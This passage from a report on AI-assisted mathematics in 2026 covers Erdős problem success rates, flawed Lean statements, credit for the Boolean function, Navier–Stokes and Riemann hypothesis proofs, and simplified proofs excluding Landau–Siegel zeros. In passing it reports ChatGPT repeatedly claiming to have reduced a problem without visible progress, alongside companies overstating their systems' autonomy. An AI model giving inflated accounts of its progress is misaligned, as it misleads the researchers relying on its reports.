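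The first two rows both come from AlphaProof Nexus, so the difference between 2.5% and 8.9% must come largely from the problems. The models in *OEIS Open* then resolved up to 30% of the same conjectures at a similar cost per success, so a low rate can also reflect the system. GPT-6 Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős is close to AlphaProof Nexus's 2.5%, but Bloom had picked those 68 problems for their difficulty. Ranking the systems would require results on the same problems, with the same budget and definition of success.

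Some ratios don't measure how often a system proves a result. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a study that reported 13 successes on 700 Erdős problems labelled "open". The 13 include solutions that the system found in existing papers, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

### What remains to check after a proof compiles

After Lean accepts a proof, people still have to check whether the formal statement matches the problem, whether someone had already published the answer, and whether the answer matters.

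A small omission in a formal statement can turn a hard problem into an easy one. Suppose that the formal version of the unit distance conjecture left out the words "for all large n". The conjecture would then have to hold for four points. With ε = 0.1, it would allow at most 4^1.1, or about 4.6, unit distances, but four points can have 5. A model could disprove this version in a few lines, and Lean would accept the disproof, but it would not help answer Erdős's question.

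Such errors occurred in *h1* (2026), where a prover resolved eight targets from a public collection of formalized open problems, but two of the statements had to be corrected first. Adamczewski rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's 147 OEIS results with comparator, which did not confirm the results for five conjectures with defective formal statements. It did accept two proofs that the original checking program had rejected for lack of computing resources, bringing the total to 144. Tsoukalas and colleagues had people review all 44 of their OEIS results and found no mismatches, but Adamczewski used the 492 statements without reviewing them all. A flawed statement is likely to be easier to resolve than the intended one, so errors are probably more common among the resolved statements than in the whole set.

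Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. The mismatches Buzzard later counted show why that confirmation matters. The 7/8 result is easier to trust than most because its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function.

The second check, for earlier publication, matters because "open" is often a loose label. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that on Bloom's website it roughly meant that at least one mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and found none. GPT-5 helped find published solutions to ten problems that the site did not mark as solved. Finding an existing solution saves mathematicians wasted effort, but it is not a new proof. eWeek recalls that OpenAI faced a backlash in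 October 2025 after staff presented GPT-5's work as mathematical breakthroughs, and that one executive deleted a post about it.

A community wiki in Terence Tao's public repository separates these kinds of contribution. *From Solvers to Research* reports that by the end of June 2026, the wiki listed AI-assisted literature searches for 77 Erdős problems and formalizations for 184. Both categories had more entries than AI working alone, as did collaborations between people and AI. The wiki includes only what people choose to report, so it is useful for seeing what AI does but not for calculating a success rate. Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models are "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging ...", a tedious job that people don't want.

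Importance is harder to establish. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most Erdős problems are isolated questions whose solutions have no broader implications. The unit distance conjecture is an exception, and the evidence for its importance came largely from what people did after the disproof. Bloom's list of 68 problems relies on one expert's taste, but he recorded his choices before any model had solved the problems. This is fairer than deciding a problem was unimportant after an AI system has solved it.

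### Which mathematics suits language models

In August 2026, Gowers tried to explain why AI had solved nearly all of the most famous problems on its record by finding counterexamples, or at least examples. He was thinking of the unit distance result, a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, and two of OpenAI's ten August results.

Gowers doubted that the logical form of a problem could be the explanation. Vinogradov's theorem, for instance, states that there is a number N beyond which every odd number is a sum of three primes. This is formally an existence claim, but nobody would call the theorem an example. Proving a general statement also requires finding suitable intermediate claims, which is again a search for something that exists.

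Gowers suggested instead that language models benefit from wide knowledge and speed, which let them try many fairly standard ideas until one works. People can't try as many, so they need what he calls a "nose", the ability to sense early which approaches are worth continuing. He guessed that models would do well where a standard or random example is enough. Checking α ≤ n/2 on a star is a simple case. He thought people might keep an advantage where the search involves working out, step by step, what properties the example must have, or learning from how a guess fails.

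His evidence was informal. Experts had often been amazed by an AI solution, then decided after looking more closely that a suitable expert would have found it with the right small hint. In his own conversations, ChatGPT would repeatedly claim to have reduced a problem to a narrower one, but after five such reductions there was no visible progress.

The pattern of counterexamples did not last. Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples, and three of GPT-6 Astra's five Erdős solutions were proofs. The October figure is not quite a fair test of Gowers's observation, which was about the most famous results. But the 7/8 theorem and, later, the Riemann hypothesis are general theorems and more famous than any of the counterexamples he listed.

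Gowers's explanation has held up better, though the evidence is mixed. Leech and colleagues report that the 7/8 manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognized one of his favourite tricks in two of the October solutions. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and remarked that the two problems could hardly be further apart. Gowers's account predicts that known methods will be applied in unexpected places, but Sauer's reaction suggests that this can take more imagination than "trying lots of things" implies.

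Repeated attempts help show how much success depends on luck. GPT-6 Astra solved Erdős problems 548 and 571 only once in three attempts each, which is consistent with success depending partly on luck. But it solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, so luck was not the main factor there. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding its August solutions at roughly $2,000, which is also some evidence against an enormous search. Still, a model can try and drop many ideas in three hours, and outsiders would need full records of its reasoning to count the failed ones.

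Gowers proposed an experiment that would need no such records. Researchers could partly shield weaker models from the mathematical literature and see which problems they solve from a carefully designed set. He also said he would be convinced that models had acquired a nose if one produced a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which concerns sets of points with no three in a line. That solution used a method unlike anything he had considered, and a flurry of work followed as people learned what else the method could do. The unit distance disproof had also led to new work within days, but Gowers knew about the disproof when he set this standard and did not suggest that it qualified.

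## Who contributed what to the Boolean function, Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs

Gowers's standard for a nose is useful only if people can tell which ideas came from the model. In three proofs from the autumn of 2026, people and AI systems divided the work in different ways, and the participants have described how. Lean has checked all three, so nobody needs to argue about their correctness. It is harder to establish who chose each problem, who supplied the strategy and who found the key steps.

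### A question about noisy bits

Suppose someone sends a string of random bits over a line that flips each bit with probability p. The receiver wants to answer one yes-or-no question about the original string. In 2013, Courtade and Kumar conjectured that the received string reveals no more about the answer to any such question than it does about the value of a single bit. In symbols, for every question g,

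I(g(X); Y) ≤ 1 − H₂(p)

Here X is the original string, Y is the received string, and I measures in bits how much Y reveals about the answer. H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty that noise adds to one bit. For strings of three bits and p = 0.1, the limit is 0.53:

| Question about the original string | Information in the received string |
|---|---|
| Is the first bit 1? | 0.53 bits |
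| Are most of the bits 1? | 0.46 bits |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | 0.20 bits |

Courtade and Kumar tested the inequality for strings of up to seven bits. *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (Chen, Gohari and colleagues, 2026) proved it for every length.

Three of the seven authors, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, had published the basic strategy in 2025. It increases the noise gradually and tracks how fast the receiver's uncertainty about the answer grows. The strings fall into two halves according to their last bit, and each half is a similar problem with one bit fewer. A lower bound on the growth therefore extends from short strings to longer ones if one inequality holds:

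ζ(a, b, e, f) ≥ A((a + b)/2, (e + f)/2) − [A(a, e) + A(b, f)]/2

For the two halves, a and b are the average probabilities of a yes, and e and f are the average uncertainties. ζ is the least that the differences between the halves can add to the growth. A, a formula for the lower bound, has to be guessed. The Hong Kong team had proposed a formula that would settle the conjecture for balanced questions, which have as many yes strings as no strings, but had not proved that it satisfies the inequality.

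A Google team was working on the same conjecture with Gemini, which ran in Stellar Colosseum, the company's many-agent harness. The system found counterexamples to a broader statement in the appendix of the Hong Kong paper. The Google researchers sent these to the Hong Kong team, who responded with new lower bounds for ζ. The two groups then began to work together. The Hong Kong team next supplied a formula that also covers unbalanced questions, which reduced the whole conjecture to an optimization problem in 14 variables.

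From that point, AI led the work. It divided the range of possible values into regions and found an argument for each. Some of these arguments need a computer to show that an inequality holds throughout a small box of values, because testing sample points would not be enough. One step covers an interval with 45,425 such boxes.

According to the paper's contribution statement, AI generated "the overwhelming majority of the novel ideas and results", but human and AI contributions were both critical. Both claims can be true because the reduction may count as only a few ideas, yet without it there would have been no 14-variable problem to solve.

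The statement is less clear about details. It credits the Hong Kong team with one principal lower bound but doesn't specify which. It also says that the model moved from the balanced to the unbalanced case "entirely without human input", although people had supplied the formula for that case. Presumably the model worked alone once it had the formula. At other stages, people told it which variables to use or which estimates were still missing. Some further ideas came from people working with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so "AI" here includes models other than Gemini.

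At about the same time, Vu Khac Ky and Tuan Tran proved the conjecture by a substantially different method. Mahdavifar and Beirami also wrote a proof, and disclosed that AI systems had produced the detailed derivations under their high-level direction. So although Gemini's contribution was important to the proof it contributed to, the conjecture would probably have been proved soon without it.

### Ten thousand agents and a rumour

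The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. Its official statement has four versions: A and B are that the flow stays smooth when no outside force acts on it, and C and D are that it can break down when a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D, in which a fluid starts at rest and its speed grows without limit in finite time.

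Awan (2026) points out in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that this does not settle the better-known question of what happens without a force. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge followed in November with a proof that the flow can break down even without a force. Pagel's (2026) review of the year, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, mentions this result.

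Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on closely related problems before OpenAI began. The two sides' accounts give this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain a breakdown of the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, under a smooth force | |
| 22 August | Verify the proof in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Begins training a new internal model |
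| 1 September | | Hears that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and launches its agents |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI | |
| 5 September | | Agents reach the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | Buckmaster talks with OpenAI | Finishes the Lean check and contacts the pair |
| 7–8 September | Publish their results | Publishes its proof |

OpenAI's staff gave versions A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. They also set easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one of these in about 50 hours by showing that the Euler equations can break down with no outside force. The staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group for follow-up prompts. With this guidance, a group of about 10,000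 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it.

Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that the model had received only the problem statement. He says he learned about the team, the easier problems and the use of Codex to write prompts only later in the conversation. If so, the first description made the system sound more autonomous than OpenAI's published account does.

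*Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by an anonymous Belgian researcher, notes that Buckmaster attributes the founding ideas to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed flows that break down under rough forces. Buckmaster and Alpöge extended this programme to smooth forces and to the Euler equations, with a great deal of help from Claude and Codex. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge had quietly chosen the forced route to the Millennium problem, that he knew of almost nobody else working on it, and that a model given only the problem statement would be unlikely to choose that route within a few days.

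He also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained their drafts. He said he did not know, and he did not accuse the company of doing so. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before it was public, but at first could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

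OpenAI soon gave a firmer answer, telling Australia's ABC that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training, as quoted in a post by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026). The user asked about all the earlier work. The two months began in about mid-July, so the assurance covers the August breakthrough but not most of the year of work before it, and it mentions only Buckmaster's prompts. Still, Awan concludes that the available evidence gives no basis for saying that OpenAI trained on the unpublished proof.

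Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means from the pair's, according to OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to theirs. The agents could have found this method themselves or drawn on the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which may well have been in the cached copy of the internet they could read. The model could also have absorbed something from earlier drafts, and the proof would look much the same in each case.

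Even a rumour with no mathematical content can help, because a company that hears a problem is within reach can more easily justify the expense of an attempt. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares this to computer security, where news that a flaw exists can be enough to set agents looking for it. OpenAI says it began because of the rumour and its new model's performance. The pair's work therefore influenced the effort even if nobody at OpenAI saw any of it.

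### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis proof came from one person, Alpöge, working with one company's model, and he has given the model generous credit. He chose the problem, which he had hoped to work on since his student days. Maier (2026) recounts in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as Lean code with a four-page note and no paper.

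Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's idea uses repeated roots. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeats, so if it vanishes m times at each of N points, then

N ≤ D/m

A larger m gives a sharper bound on N. For example, a polynomial of degree 12 has at most four points where it vanishes three times. This is difficult to carry over to whole numbers because they have no obvious counterpart to vanishing several times.

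By Alpöge's account, he began with two quite different ideas, one of them new, that worked together in a simplified setting, and he led Claude to the right analogous situation for the full problem. Claude then began to produce steps that astonished him, and he wrote that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His example involves theta lifts, constructions that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. In the proof, each theta lift in a chain imitates one repeat of a root. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand theta lifts.

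Alpöge's account is more believable because a mathematician seldom has a reason to give away credit for the Riemann hypothesis. But he works for the company that makes Claude, so he also has an interest in its success. Claude compiled the timeline in his note, which starts on 6 October, and Alpöge warns that he is partly paraphrasing a machine-written summary of mathematics he has not mastered. His account of the steps to which Claude contributed most therefore relies partly on Claude's own description.

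The checking is much better documented. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four checks, which he ran with Claude Code on servers at the University of Waterloo:

- All 175,187 files compiled.
- The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- Lean's kernel accepted every file when Rubinstein ran the proof through it again.
- nanoda, a second kernel that other programmers wrote independently, found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend.

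Rubinstein also explains why the formal statements correctly express the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization. He has written a 265-page guide with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The November draft still reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses that it does not fully prove.

On 25 November, a shorter version of the Lean proof appeared, with about 76,000 lines instead of 17 million, and it also passed its checks. Volume of text is therefore a poor measure of contribution. Most of the original lines turned out to be unnecessary, and Claude could have written nearly all 17 million even if Alpöge had supplied every important idea.

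### Evidence beyond the finished proof

A finished proof lists its steps in logical order, which is rarely the order in which anyone found them. If a proof that d(n) leaves remainder 1 when divided by 6 uses the fact that n(n+1) is even, the reader cannot tell whether a person suggested that fact, a model found it, or one of them took it from a textbook. Lean proofs make the origin of a step harder to trace in one respect, because they need not mention earlier attempts or sources.

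Prompts show what people told the system. For Navier–Stokes, they could show whether anyone steered the agents towards smooth forces before the agents proposed that route themselves. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. But if an employee had heard how the pair were approaching the problem and worded a prompt accordingly, the prompt would not show the reason for that wording.

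Transcripts also show the order of events, so a reader can see who first stated a lemma and who rejected it. They don't show what a person worked out away from the computer or what a model absorbed in training. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of the second limit involving Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that writes, checks and revises proofs. Aletheia solved several Erdős problems whose solutions were later found to be already in the literature. The team searched its reasoning logs and found no sign that it had copied the published solutions, but they accept that it could still have absorbed them indirectly, and warn of "subconscious plagiarism".

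Dated drafts can establish priority, but not whether a later discoverer saw the earlier work. Buckmaster and Alpöge's Lean check of 22 August came before OpenAI launched its agents, and OpenAI recognizes their priority on the Euler equations with a force.

An ablation, which repeats the work with one ingredient removed, would give the most direct evidence of what made a difference. Feng and colleagues tested Aletheia's harness this way by giving the same prompts to Gemini Deep Think, which used the same base model without the harness. Deep Think solved 8 of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly, using about twice as much computation per problem. It also reproduced the AI's contribution to three of five research papers. The harness seems to have mattered for some of the results, but a few runs on selected successes can't show precisely how much.

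Nobody has published a similar test of the human contributions to the three autumn proofs. Researchers could run one by withholding the Hong Kong team's reduction for the Boolean conjecture, the guidance that OpenAI's staff passed between groups for Navier–Stokes, and Alpöge's simplified setting for the Riemann hypothesis. They would need models and search tools that predate the proofs, and several runs of each version.

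Cost is also an obstacle. Willison estimates that the text OpenAI's agents produced on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million per run.

### Placing the proofs on a scale

Feng and colleagues proposed in February that mathematicians describe AI-assisted results on two separate scales. The scale for autonomy has three levels:

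- **H, primarily human:** people produce the core mathematics, and AI helps with matters such as literature searches and routine proofs.
- **C, collaboration:** people and AI both contribute in an essential way.
- **A, essentially autonomous:** AI produces the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

A result can still be A if people posed the original question or edited the final paper. If AI only inspires a person's idea, the result is H.

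Significance is rated from 0 to 4. Level 0 is suitable for an olympiad or a doctoral exercise. Level 1 is new but too minor for a professional paper, and level 2 is publishable in a good journal. Level 3 is a major advance published in one of the five leading general journals. Level 4 is for landmarks of generational importance, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Feng and colleagues insist that only experts in the relevant field can judge significance, so the last row of this table is provisional.

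| | Boolean functions | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem | Both teams, from the literature | OpenAI's staff, after a rumour | Alpöge |
| Who supplied the strategy | The Hong Kong team | The agents, by OpenAI's account | Alpöge at first, then Claude as well |
| Who found the key steps | Mostly AI, with some bounds from people | The agents | Both, with Claude ahead towards the end |
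| How it was checked | Lean, with AI help in formalizing | Lean, with GPT-6 Astra formalizing | Lean, then Rubinstein and others |
| Autonomy | C | A or C | C |
| Significance | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | 4 |

The Navier–Stokes proof is hard to classify because its level depends on what counts as "essential". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI says the guidance it passed between groups came from the agents' own results. On that account, AI generated all the mathematics, and A is the natural level. But if the agents would have failed without people deciding what to pass on and where to send more agents, C is more accurate.

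The scale has a rule for AI that inspires people, but its definitions don't cover the rumoured case, in which people's work inspired a company to use its AI on a problem.

Level C also covers very different partnerships. In the Boolean proof, people supplied a framework and AI did most of the work within it. Alpöge started his proof with an analogy, and Claude extended it into mathematics he did not know well. Lackenby's proof about finite groups would also be Level C, although he repaired a strategy that the machine supplied. A contribution statement organized by role is therefore more informative than a letter.

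Feng and colleagues use short "interaction cards" for this purpose. In the card for a paper by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo, a person poses a harder version of a problem, Aletheia gives an outline and several key lemmas, and the two mathematicians work out the details with simpler proofs of their own. The card links to the raw prompts and outputs. For any result at level C or A, Feng and colleagues suggest publishing at least the exchanges that contain the essential new insights.

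The significance scale has aged quickly. In February, its creators knew of no autonomous result that came close to level 3. The scale's criteria also suit some fields better than others. A paper on information theory may never go to one of the five general journals, even if specialists value it highly.

Feng and colleagues warn that AI companies have an obvious incentive to exaggerate what their systems do, and that mathematicians can gain publicity by overstating AI's part in their own work. Employees of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote or helped write the main accounts of these three proofs. Buckmaster had the opposite incentive, to protect the credit for his own work. These incentives are a reason to publish the records behind the accounts, though they do not make the accounts false.

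### Whose name goes on the paper

Mathematicians and AI companies also disagree about who can be an author. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for people, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Anthropic lists Claude as an author, and OpenAI signs papers as a company.

Feng and colleagues would not list AI as an author, even where its contribution would earn a person co-authorship, because an author must take responsibility for everything in a paper and, in their view, only people can do that. That responsibility covers the exposition and citations, which Lean does not check, and so includes faults such as the missing citations that First Proof's referees found. Feng and colleagues therefore had people write the final versions of their papers, starting from Aletheia's output.

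The best argument for listing Claude as an author is that if Alpöge alone signed a paper on the Riemann hypothesis, readers would credit him with steps he attributes to the model. But a model can't take responsibility for a paper's citations in the way Feng and colleagues require. Alpöge has taken on some of the responsibility by promising to work through the argument and write it up properly.

The Boolean paper lists seven people as its authors and describes what AI did in a separate section on page 64. This keeps responsibility with named people and discloses the model's contribution, though readers who stop before that page will miss it.

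A company byline suits a project involving thousands of agents and a team of employees. It also names somebody who can answer for mistakes, as OpenAI did when it withdrew three flawed manuscripts in October. The anonymous Belgian essay objects that readers cannot tell from the Navier–Stokes paper's sole byline, "OPENAI", where the strategy came from, what the researchers contributed and what the agents did. The byline also leaves readers without a named mathematician to ask about the argument.

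That paper could have had a different byline. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI proposed that he write a paper presenting its result, with an acknowledgement that an internal model had found the proof, but without Alpöge as a co-author. OpenAI says it offered a simultaneous release and a joint announcement recognizing the pair's priority. Buckmaster, who had not seen the proof, declined. If he had accepted, the byline would have named someone who could be held responsible for the proof but had not found it.

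In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Qi Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes separating credit from the byline. Anyone judging a paper as human research would subtract everything standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The remaining contribution might be the choice of problem, a decisive reformulation or a new concept. Guo also says papers should disclose which functions AI performed, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing proofs.

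Under Guo's rule, the Hong Kong team would get credit for its reduction only if standard tools could not have found it, and nobody has tested that. The result of such a test would also change as the tools improve, so a mathematician could lose credit for an idea years after having it. The rule would work better if assessors kept copies of the tools available when the person did the work and used those for the comparison.

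## Landau–Siegel zeros: turning an AI proof into one people understand

Alpöge still has to turn the Riemann hypothesis proof into an argument other people can follow. In October, number theorists did this for another AI proof within weeks. That proof concerned Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the usual behaviour of the primes that mathematicians had spent decades trying to rule out. OpenAI's manuscript, part of its release that month, was nine pages long and hard to read. Simpler versions followed, most written with help from AI.

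### What such a zero would do to the primes

Every prime above 2 leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and in the long run half the primes fall into each group. Number theorists record the split with a character, a function χ that equals +1 for the first group and −1 for the second, so χ(5) = +1 and χ(7) = −1. They study it through an L-function:

L(s, χ) = 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

The same split can also be described using squares. For an odd prime p, χ(p) = +1 if −1 differs from a square by a multiple of p. For example, χ(5) = +1 because 2² − (−1) = 5. Replacing −1 with other numbers d gives other characters, each with its own L-function and its own modulus q. The remainder when p is divided by q decides which side of the split p falls on. For −1, q is 4.

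A Landau–Siegel zero would be a real number β, extremely close to 1, at which one of these L-functions equals 0. OpenAI proved that no zero can be that close. For some fixed c > 0, every real zero β between 0 and 1 satisfies

(1 − β) log q ≥ c

A zero much closer to 1, called a Landau–Siegel zero, would make χ(p) = −1 for most primes up to a large power of q, as Banks (2026) explains in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist*. Something similar happens on a small scale when d = −163 and q = 163. All 12 primes below 41 have χ = −1, while the next three, 41, 43 and 47, have χ = +1. Among larger primes, the two values occur about equally often.

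As long as such a zero was possible, estimates of how evenly primes divide among remainders had to allow for it. Carl Siegel's classic bound on β also contains a constant that his method gives no way to compute. But mathematicians could have used such a zero to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In February, Lu, Zaman and Zhao had ruled out zeros with (1 − β) log q ≤ 1/5 for every q up to 10 billion (*Numerical computations concerning Landau–Siegel zeros*, 2026).

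OpenAI's 7/8 theorem, from the same release, also covers these L-functions and so already excludes Landau–Siegel zeros. So the number theorists who worked on the nine-page proof wanted to understand how a short argument using mostly familiar tools had succeeded where they had failed, rather than to establish a new fact.

### From nine pages to three

William Banks found the original proof terse. It derives a contradiction from assuming an endless sequence of exceptions, so it gives no value for c. By 11 October Banks had written out every step in 19 pages and obtained c = 0.003. On 19 October Tao posted a sketch of the proof, in which he called a version by Ben Green of Oxford "particularly elegant". Green had reached that version in conversations with GPT-6 Astra, and he wrote that "no human originality is claimed".

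Quanta Magazine describes an emerging competition to find the shortest and simplest proof. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, shortened Green's version to three pages. He denies that length was the aim, saying "I was trying to optimise for more elementary classical machinery." *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros* (Kerr, 2026) replaces the central step of the original. In November, Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal produced a more precise version while preparing to teach the subject (*Consequences of "No Siegel zeros"*, 2026).

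| Version | What it changed | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Original proof, with no value for c | OpenAI's model found it |
| Banks | Every step in full; c = 0.003 | Claude helped with a report and a first draft |
| Green | A tighter main bound | Astra, in conversation |
| Barreto | Three pages, with more elementary tools | Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Kerr | A counting argument in place of the determinant | ChatGPT helped develop the mathematics |
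| Granville | Sharper estimates and new applications | Claude helped with technical details |

### Why the zeros cannot exist

The proof gives each prime p the weight (log p)/p, so the weights of the primes up to x add up to about log x. If a Landau–Siegel zero existed, the primes with χ(p) = −1 would account for nearly all of this total, but OpenAI's argument shows that their share must be smaller.

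The effect of the zero follows from a classical inequality. Suppose that (1 − β) log q = 0.001 and q is large. With the constants Banks calculated, the primes up to q²⁰ with χ(p) = +1 carry at most about 8% of the weight, leaving at least about 92% for those with χ(p) = −1.

To limit the weight on those primes, the proof uses numbers of the form α = u + v√d, where u and v are whole numbers. The conjugate of α is u − v√d. If χ(p) = −1, then α to the power p equals the conjugate of α, up to a multiple of p. For example, if d = −1 and p = 3, then √d is i and (2 + i)³ = 2 + 11i. Subtracting the conjugate, 2 − i, leaves 12i, a multiple of 3.

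The next step packs many such multiples into a single number, a determinant. A small example shows how:

| | α = 1 + i | α = 2 + i |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugate of α | 1 − i | 2 − i |
| α³ | −2 + 2i | 2 + 11i |
| α³ minus the conjugate | −3 + 3i | 12i |

The determinant of the top two rows is

(1 − i)(2 + 11i) − (2 − i)(−2 + 2i) = 15 + 3i

Subtracting one row from another never changes a determinant, so the row of differences can replace the row of cubes. Every difference is a multiple of 3, so the determinant must also be a multiple of 3, and 15 + 3i = 3(5 + i).

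Granville's version uses a huge grid of this kind. In a row of kth powers, repeated subtraction brings out about k/p factors of p for every prime p up to x with χ(p) = −1, except the very smallest. Those factors add about k(log p)/p to the logarithm of the determinant, so the row adds about k times the total weight of these primes. But the row's entries are no larger than about |α|ᵏ, so it can add at most about k log |α|. If the determinant isn't zero, the total weight is therefore at most about log |α|.

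That leaves the size of α. The proof needs about 2x different values of α, and since u and v form a two-dimensional grid, there are enough with size at most about √x × q^(1/4). Taking logarithms gives the bound, in which C is a constant:

total weight ≤ ½ log x + ¼ log q + log log x + C

For x = q²⁰, the first two terms come to about 51% of log x, and the others are negligible when q is large. The zero required 92%, so it can't exist.

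The argument fails if the determinant is zero. Granville shows that some choice of columns makes it nonzero, because otherwise a certain polynomial would have more roots, counting repeats, than its degree allows. Stepanov's method, the starting point for Alpöge's proof, uses the same limit on the number of roots.

OpenAI's original also uses √2, which makes the grid four-dimensional. By Banks's account, its main term allows these primes up to 13/16 (81%) of the weight, which is still enough for a contradiction. The later versions are therefore simpler and stronger. Kerr doesn't use the determinant. He counts more polynomials than there are possible lists of remainders, so two must share a list. Their difference is zero at every point of the grid, which a 1981 theorem by David Masser rules out for a polynomial of such low degree.

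### AI in the explaining role

Kerr, who works at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, told Quanta Magazine that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He first asks an AI system to explain the new ideas or the "big picture", then tries to fill in the details himself. When he gets stuck, he asks it more questions. He compares this to asking a human author to explain a paper.

Filling in the details is a check on the explanation, because Kerr would probably have failed to build a proof from a mistaken overview. He also replaced the argument's central step with a different one, which is some evidence that he understood the argument. But he thanks Banks for a draft that led to the paper and ChatGPT for help with the mathematics, and the paper doesn't show how much he relied on the AI's explanations.

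Earlier in the process, Claude helped Banks write a report on OpenAI's manuscript and an expanded draft of the proof. He then went through the draft line by line, rewriting arguments and changing notation, and he writes that he has verified every line. This is good evidence that he can reproduce the argument, but he had to do a great deal of work himself after Claude helped explain it.

Shortening a proof used to be strong evidence that a mathematician understood it, because it required seeing which steps mattered. Models can now do the shortening, so a short proof is weaker evidence. Green's disclaimer is a reminder that readers can't tell from an elegant proof what its human author learned from the conversation.

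Extensions of the proof are more informative if people supply the ideas. Granville used the bound on the weights to give an elementary proof of a form of Linnik's theorem. For every large Q, and every remainder a that shares no factor with Q, some prime no larger than Q¹³⁸ leaves remainder a when divided by Q. Mathematicians already knew this with an exponent of 5, but only by much harder methods. Granville writes that Claude helped with technical details, and that the ideas came from the literature, two colleagues and himself. Others have extended the argument too. *Landau-Siegel zeros over a base field and effective Brauer-Siegel* (2026) takes it to other number systems. Victor Zhenyu Guo's *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros* (2026) raises c to 1/100 for every q without complex analysis.

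Granville plans to teach from his notes next semester. If his students can then prove the bound or adapt it without a model's help, that will be better evidence than any of these papers, since the students are new to the argument and he is an expert.

*An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) proposes using AI to compare the explanations. The number 163 is the largest of nine values of D for which the number system built from √−D has unique factorization, as the whole numbers do. Kurt Heegner proved in 1952 that there is no tenth. A very large tenth value would produce a Landau–Siegel zero, so each new proof should give an upper limit on any tenth value without using Heegner's method. Tao asks people to use AI tools to calculate this limit for each version. Dorian Goldfeld's approach from 1976 gave a limit of e⁷⁰⁰⁰, which Joseph Oesterlé later lowered to e⁵⁵. The calculations would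 be tedious for people, but the results could show which version of the argument is strongest.

In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Max Weinreich (2026) argues that AI explanations leave people with too little to do. Weinreich compares them to a trick in which a novice plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure of a win or two draws, but has only carried messages. Weinreich also argues that writing a proof is an irreplaceable step towards understanding it. The objection applies to someone who posts a model's summary unchanged. It applies less to Banks, who rewrote the argument as he checked it, or Granville, who connected it to other people's theorems.

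### Does a proof need people to have value?

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that correctness is not what makes a proof valuable. By a correct proof they mean one that someone could formalize. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

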